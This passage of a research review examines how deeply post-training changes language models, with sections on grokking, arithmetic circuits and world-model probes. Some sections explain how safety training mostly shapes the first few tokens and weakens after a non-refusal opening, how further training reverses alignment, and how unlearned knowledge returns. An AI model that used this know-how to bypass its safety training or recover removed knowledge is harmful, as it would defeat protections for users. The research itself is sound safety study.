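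Searching for the shortest program can also favour shortcuts. If the longest option is correct in 80% of multiple-choice exam questions, a tiny program can score 80% by always choosing it, without using a model. This is less of a concern for GSM8K, where models with random weights almost always failed. But a pretrained model might solve many of the problems by matching them to familiar types, and a short prompt could bring out that ability as easily as a general understanding of arithmetic.

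Low complexity is therefore evidence about the training added after pretraining, and other tests are needed to establish what the model had learned in pretraining. Laubrock's stitching and patching experiments on the models' internals suggest that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text but not for the model as a whole.

### Changing only the final matrix

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. They defined it as whatever a model can gain from a change to its final matrix. They froze all the layers of a base Llama 2 model and trained only this matrix to imitate the next-token probabilities of the post-trained chat version. The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

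| Test | Base model | Base model with new final matrix | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| True and informative answers to misleading questions | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.77 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Harm score (1 is best) | 3.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The new matrix reproduced all the improvement in toxicity and harm, but only about half of the improvement in mathematics. In one problem, a customer buys pastries for $204, $160 and $330. The base model added up the prices per dozen, while the chat model gave the correct total of $694. With the new matrix, the model set out the right steps but gave the total as $894.

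Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment mostly changes a model's style in safety tasks, but that reasoning needs deeper changes. However, style and reasoning are hard to separate, because a change that only makes a model write out more steps can also improve its calculations.

Their definition also depends on layer position. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that training only the output layer of Olmo3-7B gave long programs with low accuracy compared with other methods. But a prompt or a small change elsewhere in the model may still easily bring out a skill that training the output layer can't. The experiment therefore shows what the output layer can do alone, but it can't show that the skills it failed to bring out were new knowledge.

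### Depth over output tokens

The new matrix matched the chat model almost perfectly over roughly the first ten tokens of a response, and less well after that. Qi and colleagues had found a related pattern in safety training. They compared the next-token probabilities of base and post-trained models at each position *k* in a set of harmful answers, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_v p_{\text{post}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{post}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

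Here *x* is the request, *y*<sub><*k*</sub> is the part of the answer before token *k*, and the sum covers every possible next token *v*. The divergence is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. If the post-trained model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the base model gives 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is about 1.76. If the post-trained model gives 0.6 and 0.4 and the base model gives 0.5 and 0.5, it is about 0.02.

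In both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones, so post-training had mainly changed how the models began their responses. The post-trained Llama model began 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

Those openings can have a large effect even without post-training. The base Llama model gave harmful responses to 68.6% of the requests, but this fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% when the researchers started its response with a refusal phrase. The model had already learned in pretraining that a response that starts as a refusal usually continues as one, so post-training could achieve most of its effect by making the opening more likely.

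Qi and colleagues think ordinary training encourages this shortcut. People rarely write example responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that nearly always refuses at the start gets almost no feedback on what to do after a different opening. As a result, the training gave much less protection once a response had begun without a refusal.

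Training can avoid this pattern. When the researchers added examples of responses that recover from a bad start, the effect of safety training extended further into the response and the models resisted several kinds of attack better. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* reports a similar improvement with a staged training method. Between tokens 20 and 100, its measure of how strongly training suppresses harmful text averaged 9.0 across three models with the staged method, compared with 3.3 for standard training.

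A change in a few tokens can still depend on knowledge that the model has learned well. To refuse the right requests, a model has to recognise which ones are harmful, which may require understanding the whole prompt well. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signs of harmfulness in the activations became easier to detect as a harmful response got longer. They were clearest at inserted tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. The models could represent the harm even when their output didn't reflect it.

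Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, inserted short safety judgements throughout the pretraining text of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which made its safety behaviour harder to undo. They also found, in an artificial world of drugs and their effects, that a model could sometimes work out harmful information from harmless statements even after they removed the explicitly harmful ones from the training data. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), the idea that safety training changes outputs more than representations is still a hypothesis and depends on the model and the experiment.

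### Moving back towards pretraining behaviour

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, studied how easily further training reverses post-training. They propose that models are "elastic", meaning they tend to stay close to what they learned in pretraining and return towards it when later training disturbs them.

Their theory compares a model to springs joined end to end. The same force stretches a stiff spring less than a loose one, and in the theory, the size of a dataset has the role of stiffness:

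$$|D_{\text{pretraining}}|\,\Delta_{\text{pretraining}}\;\approx\;|D_{\text{post-training}}|\,\Delta_{\text{post-training}}$$

Each Δ is the change in how well the model fits that dataset after a disturbance. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger than the post-training dataset, the fit to the post-training data changes about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The proof relies on assumptions about the distribution of the data. It also treats the datasets as if the model had learned them together, whereas developers train on them one after another.

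In one experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the responses of later ones (forwards) and later versions on the responses of earlier ones (backwards). The training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, the losses for the first two versions were 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, but some of the other gaps were below 0.001. A lower loss might only mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

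In a second experiment, researchers trained models to write positive film reviews or safe answers, then briefly trained them to do the opposite. Models given more of the original training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the models had nearly returned to their pretraining behaviour. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

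The results show that more post-training doesn't always make a behaviour last longer. However, the second round of training taught the opposite behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that models drift back by themselves. A behaviour may also disappear quickly without the underlying ability being lost, so a model that stops writing positive reviews may still be able to recognise one.

### Relearning after unlearning

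Unlearning methods try to remove particular knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. Researchers can test whether the knowledge is gone or only unused by measuring how quickly the model relearns it, since people often relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it.

It is hard to know how fast a model would learn the material if none of it remained. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by testing whether relearning some facts also brought back unrelated ones. For example, the date of one historical event doesn't usually reveal the date of another, so if relearning the first also brings back the second, the second must still have been in the weights.

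For facts learned in pretraining, the models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining, with all three unlearning methods tested. For invented birthdays taught by fine-tuning, recovery was below 35% with two of the methods. Deeb and Roger tested only one fine-tuned dataset, but they suspect that fine-tuned knowledge is more superficial and easier to remove, which fits the wrappers that Jain and colleagues found.

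They also checked the test on knowledge whose location they knew. They taught a model birthdays by training only the lower half of its layers, then trained only the upper half to hide them. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, and relearning other birthdays raised it to 83%. The test had found knowledge in the lower layers that the upper layers concealed. It could still miss facts that are hidden separately, so failing to recover a fact doesn't prove that it is gone.

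Other studies use a comparison model to show how fast learning would be without the earlier knowledge. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), models relearned old associations faster than they learned new ones after the same amount of exposure. Earlier training on the same question with a different answer gave no such advantage, so practice with the question alone doesn't explain the result. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) compares image classifiers that have unlearned a category with classifiers retrained without it, and counts only recovery beyond that of the retrained classifiers as evidence of remaining knowledge.

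How readily a model recovers what it unlearned can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) tested image generators in a similar way. Compared with a model retrained without the unlearned data, all of them recovered a handwritten digit less readily and a feature of faces more readily. For language models, *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that similar sentence structure is a major reason forgotten answers return, even when the new text is about different people or things. With a test that uses only one sentence format, researchers could therefore mistake a return of the format for a return of the knowledge.

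Relearning can also show which layers keep a trace of earlier training. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them completely to another. After the switch from German to French, accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% measured when the researchers gave the model's output stage shuffled input instead of real speech. Models still relearned a lost language 14% faster than models that had never learned it. They also had an advantage over models first trained on a related language.

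The traces were mainly in the lowest four of the 12 layers that process the sound. Replacing the earliest layers with those of a model that had never learned the language removed a significant part of the advantage. Probes identified the lost language's speech sounds better in these models than in models that had never learned it, but this difference disappeared in the upper layers. The models had therefore mostly retained a sensitivity to sounds, which made relearning faster although they could no longer recognise the language.

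## Tests on tasks whose correct solution is known

Relearning tests can show that earlier training has left a trace, but not whether a model had learned a general rule or a collection of shortcuts. In arithmetic, planetary orbits and board games, researchers know the rule that produces the data, so they can check whether a network follows it. Most subjects don't allow such an exact comparison because nobody can write the rule down in full.

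### Grokking

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Modulo 11, the numbers run from 0 to 10 and then start again, so 5 + 9 is 3. A network could memorise the answer for each pair of numbers, or learn a method that works for every pair.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but still did badly on the test pairs. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

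These networks grokked only with weight decay or some other method that discourages memorisation. With enough training pairs, they generalised without the delay, so *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) used only 20% of the pairs modulo 97.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues examined the weights and found that the finished network adds numbers by rotating around a circle. For example, one can work out 5 + 9 modulo 11 this way by spacing the numbers 0 to 10 evenly around a circle, about 32.7° apart. Then 5 is at 163.6° and 9 is at 294.5°. The two angles add up to 458.2°, which is one full turn plus 98.2°, the position of 3.

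The network stores each number as sines and cosines, so it can't add the angles directly. Its attention and MLP combine them using standard identities such as

$$\cos(w(a+b))=\cos(wa)\cos(wb)-\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

where *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. For 5 and 9, this gives (−0.959)(0.415) − (0.282)(−0.910) ≈ −0.14, which is the cosine of 98.2°.

The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score based on how close it is to that position. On a single circle, the right answer scores 1 but its neighbours score 0.84, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore uses several circles, on which each step covers a larger angle, and adds up the scores:

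$$\text{score}(c)\approx\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big),\qquad w_k=\frac{2\pi k}{P}$$

*P* is the modulus, *k* is the number of full turns that the *P* numbers make around the circle, and *α* is the weight of each circle. With three equally weighted circles, the scores for 5 + 9 modulo 11 are:

| Candidate answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
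| 2 or 4 | 0.84 | 0.42 | −0.14 | 1.1 |
| 1 or 5 | 0.42 | −0.65 | −0.96 | −1.2 |
| 0 or 6 | −0.14 | −0.96 | 0.42 | −0.7 |
| 7 or 10 | −0.65 | −0.14 | 0.84 | 0.0 |
| 8 or 9 | −0.96 | 0.84 | −0.65 | −0.8 |

The network for addition modulo 113 used five circles, each with its own frequency. A sum over these five frequencies explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. If the network had still relied on memorised answers, the second removal should have raised the loss.

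Methods other than rotation also work. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to learn qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task. A network that doesn't use the expected algorithm may therefore have found another general one.

### How the rule formed during training

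Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could measure how much earlier versions of the network relied on them. Restricted loss is the loss when only these frequencies remain in the output, and excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when they are removed. Memorised answers are spread over many frequencies, so removing five should hardly affect them.

| Passes through the data | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on test pairs |
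|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Continues to fall | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network first memorised the training pairs. It then gradually switched to using rotation to compute the answers for the same pairs, although its training accuracy was already perfect and its test results had barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. A network can therefore have a well-developed rule while its test score is still poor.

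The network had only one layer and both solutions used it, so layer position would not have distinguished the two. Nanda and colleagues could distinguish them by frequency, but only because they had already worked out the final algorithm.

### Arithmetic in pretrained language models

Language models learn arithmetic from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J solve short problems such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer with a single token. These models date from 2021 to 2024, and the results don't show what current models can calculate when they write out their working.

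Activation patching on Llama 3 8B showed that a few attention heads copy information about the numbers and the operator in an arithmetic problem to the final position. MLPs in the upper half of the network, layers 16 to 32, then produce the answer. Probes could read the answer accurately only from the final position at layer 16 or later. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) found a similar boundary near layer 16 for three-digit addition.

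About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these MLPs were enough to produce most of the model's performance on each type of problem. Many responded to simple patterns. One neuron in layer 24 responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those numbers. If a second neuron raises the scores of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers between 140 and 160, only 158 is raised by all three. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", meaning a set of narrow rules that each help with some problems. They matched 91% of the important neurons to at least one kind of heuristic.

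One of two tests of the explanation switched off all the neurons for one kind of heuristic, such as those that respond when the first number is even. On problems that fitted the heuristic, accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. It fell less on problems that didn't fit. Accuracy didn't drop to zero, partly because several other heuristics supported each answer.

In the second test, the researchers removed neurons whose heuristics should apply to a chosen problem. This lowered accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics didn't apply. In Pythia, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. The heuristics had developed gradually, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method.

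These tests show that the neurons matter for the problems they respond to, but it is harder to show that these neurons aren't part of a single algorithm. The researchers also chose the categories by looking for patterns that people can recognise.

### An algorithm in the same models

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a slightly newer Llama model and reached a different conclusion. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The models then add by a form of rotation, much like the small networks trained on modular addition.

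In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two numbers to the final position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark changed the first number in a problem, then patched in either the full activations for the original number or a helix described by only nine functions of that number. The full activations raised the score of the original answer by up to 8.34, and the helix raised it by up to 7.21.

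The two accounts partly overlap. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is a narrow heuristic when studied alone, but it could also be responding to one position on the circle that repeats every 10 numbers. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use these repeating features but consider them only part of the mechanism. For some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the helix worked less well than a general statistical summary of the activations. GPT-J also got only 80.5% of additions of two numbers below 100 right, so if it uses rotation, it does so imperfectly. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still treats a unified explanation as an open problem.

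Reuse of a mechanism in related tasks is better evidence of integration than the shape of the neurons. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about repeating things such as months. To find the month six months after August, for example, it would add 8 and 6 to get 14, then convert 14 to February. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that such reuse is a reason to expect the model to handle unfamiliar additions. It also notes that the mechanism consists of parallel calculations that are ambiguous individually and give a clear answer only when combined, a description that would also fit many heuristics.

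### The inductive bias probe

A model that has learned a general rule should more easily learn other tasks that depend on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a test called an inductive bias probe. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test involves retraining the model and examining how it extrapolates.

In one experiment, sequences of moves describe a walk along a line with five positions. From position 1, "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on a small set of labelled sequences. They have it label new sequences, and repeat the process with 100 different datasets. A model that tracks position should give two sequences the same label whenever they end in the same place, even if neither was in the fine-tuning data.

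Before rescaling, the two measures are

$$\text{R-IB}=\Pr[\hat m(x)=\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')]$$

$$\text{D-IB}=\Pr[\hat m(x)\ne\hat m(x')\mid \phi(x)\ne\phi(x')]$$

where *m̂* is the fine-tuned model's answer and *φ* is the true state, such as the position on the line. R-IB measures whether the model treats the same state alike, and D-IB measures whether it separates different states. A model that gave every input the same label would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

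Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on the board game Othello. The models' top choice was a legal move about 90% of the time, but the transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for an untrained transformer. The pretrained models tended to treat different boards alike when the boards allowed the same next moves, which is enough to predict legal moves but not to answer other questions about the board.

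Their best-known experiment used planetary orbits. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems almost perfectly. Those positions follow Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force between a planet and its star depends on their masses and distance:

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers fine-tuned the model to predict the forces on planets in our solar system, using 1% of the points as examples, and its predictions for the other points were poor. They also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none close to Newton's. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which doesn't depend on distance. The search found the correct law each time for a comparison model with access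 to the true masses, positions and velocities.

### Whether the fine-tuning caused the failure

The test assumes that fine-tuning reveals what a model has learned, but fine-tuning can also damage it. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and compared fine-tuning with a linear probe on the frozen model. The table gives the correlation between predicted and true forces on 50 test sets unlike the training data:

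| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw input | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the frozen model, layer 9 | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer only | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole model | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning left the early layers' representations almost unchanged, but CKA between the two versions fell below 0.2 in the deeper layers. Information about speed and distance became harder to read, while information about mass remained. Internò and colleagues attribute this to the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This explanation fits the experiment on our solar system better than the one with 10,000 systems.

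Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is. On a supernova simulation that the models predicted badly, a probe for energy on the frozen model reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. The model probably learned the task during fine-tuning.

The frozen probe, like any probe, can't show that the model used the information about force to predict orbits. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that better readings of physical quantities don't automatically lead to more reliable long-term predictions. The original result is therefore still evidence that the model didn't readily apply Newton's law to new tasks, but not that it had learned nothing about force.

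Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found other reasons for the failure. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together, and it did this only roughly. Liu and colleagues trained models on continuous coordinates instead and varied how many earlier positions they could see:

| Positions visible | Fit of probes for force (*R*²) | Fit of probes for the shape of the orbit (*R*²) |
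|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

Models given a long history of a planet's positions mainly represented the ellipse it follows, as Kepler did, while models given only two positions represented the force, as Newton did. The models with a long history also predicted orbits more accurately. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's law because it has learned another rule that suits its training task better.

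### Changing the form of a problem

For school mathematics, researchers usually can't inspect a complete algorithm, but they can change how a problem is presented while keeping the problem itself the same. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) tests current models this way, including gpt-oss-120b at three levels of reasoning effort, Qwen3.5-4B and Olmo-3-7B-Think. It takes only problems that a model solves every time in their original form, then changes the wording, names or setting, or adds typos or distracting information.

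The label depends on the largest drop in accuracy across all the kinds of rewrite:

$$\Delta=\max_{\phi}(a_0-a_\phi)$$

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy on the original problem and *a*<sub>φ</sub> is the accuracy on one kind of rewrite. A solution counts as robust if the largest drop in accuracy is at most 0.10, and as "spurious" if it is at least 0.25. If a model scores 1.00 on the original, 0.95 after rewording and 0.70 with distracting information, the largest drop is 0.30 and the solution counts as spurious, even though rewording lowered accuracy by only 0.05.

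The word "spurious" may be too strong for some of these cases. Distracting information can mislead a model that knows the method, just as it can mislead a person, and taking the largest of several drops gives more weight to chance failures. Rewrites that add a condition making the problem impossible are especially useful. A model that has only recognised a familiar problem might give the old answer, while one that follows the reasoning should report that there is no solution.

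Sensitivity to form can also become more noticeable as models improve. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tested models including Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B, found that on some benchmarks, models differed mainly in how they coped with typing errors and changes to the prompt. It suggests that many models already handle the content of these benchmarks about equally well, so the remaining differences come from form.

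### When heuristics amount to a rule

A model with enough heuristics can give the same answers as a rule on every test. In the extreme case, a table of all 12,769 sums modulo 113 gives the same answers as a network that computes them by rotation. Testing on pairs held back from training can distinguish the two methods, but if a network has seen every pair, its answers can't show which one it uses. Testing a number outside the original 113 wouldn't help either, because the rotation network has no representation for it.

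Researchers can still compare how compact the methods are. There are about 500,000 additions in which both numbers and the result are between 0 and 1,000. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 3,200 neurons in the upper half of Llama 3 8B to explain most of its performance on addition, far too few for one neuron per addition. The heuristics are therefore more general than a list of memorised answers, even if they are less general than the method people learn at school.

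A model's mistakes can also help show whether it uses the correct rule or a heuristic. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) compares how well the correct rule and several heuristics predict a model's answers. For example, when asked whether 2 km or 900 m is longer, a model that compares only the numbers would choose 900 m. A model that compares only the units would correctly choose 2 km, but it would also choose 2 km over 9,000 m, which is wrong.

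All these comparisons depend on which changes researchers allow. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) lists six kinds of change that should leave an answer the same. Most people would accept rewording as a fair test, but the list also includes conflicting instructions, which might reasonably lead a model to change its answer.

The orbit models have the same difficulty. Kepler's ellipses are enough to predict where a planet will be next month, but they fail if a spacecraft fires its engine, because its path no longer follows the old ellipse. Researchers have to decide before the test whether the domain includes engines, because that determines whether a model that uses ellipses has learned the domain in depth.

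### From small networks to large models

Some of what researchers found in small networks also appears in large ones, most clearly repeating number features and a form of rotation. But a small network trained thousands of times on one task can use all its weights for a single clean solution, while a language model also needs its weights for many tasks other than arithmetic.

Training data may explain part of the difference. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) trained a small transformer to multiply numbers, with a space before each digit of the answer. The model used the space to represent the digit carried over from the previous column. The study argues that this doesn't contradict the evidence that large models use heuristics, because their training data never required them to carry digits systematically. Training the same small model on a mixture closer to ordinary web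 text would help test this explanation.

In models that write out their calculations, it is harder to show that a carried digit works as the rule requires. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) could read the carry from the activations. The researchers then tried to switch it between 0 and 1 by shifting the activations along directions chosen for that purpose, which should have changed just one digit of the answer. This produced the expected answer in 1 of 64 cases for one version of the model and 8 of 64 for another, and patching in activations from another problem never produced it. The carry might work differently from how the researchers assumed, or they might have changed the wrong part of the model.

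The methods are also difficult to transfer. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to understand one layer, and their progress measures apply only to the kind of task they studied. To track a model's knowledge of law or medicine in the same way, researchers would first need to know what a complete solution looks like inside the network.
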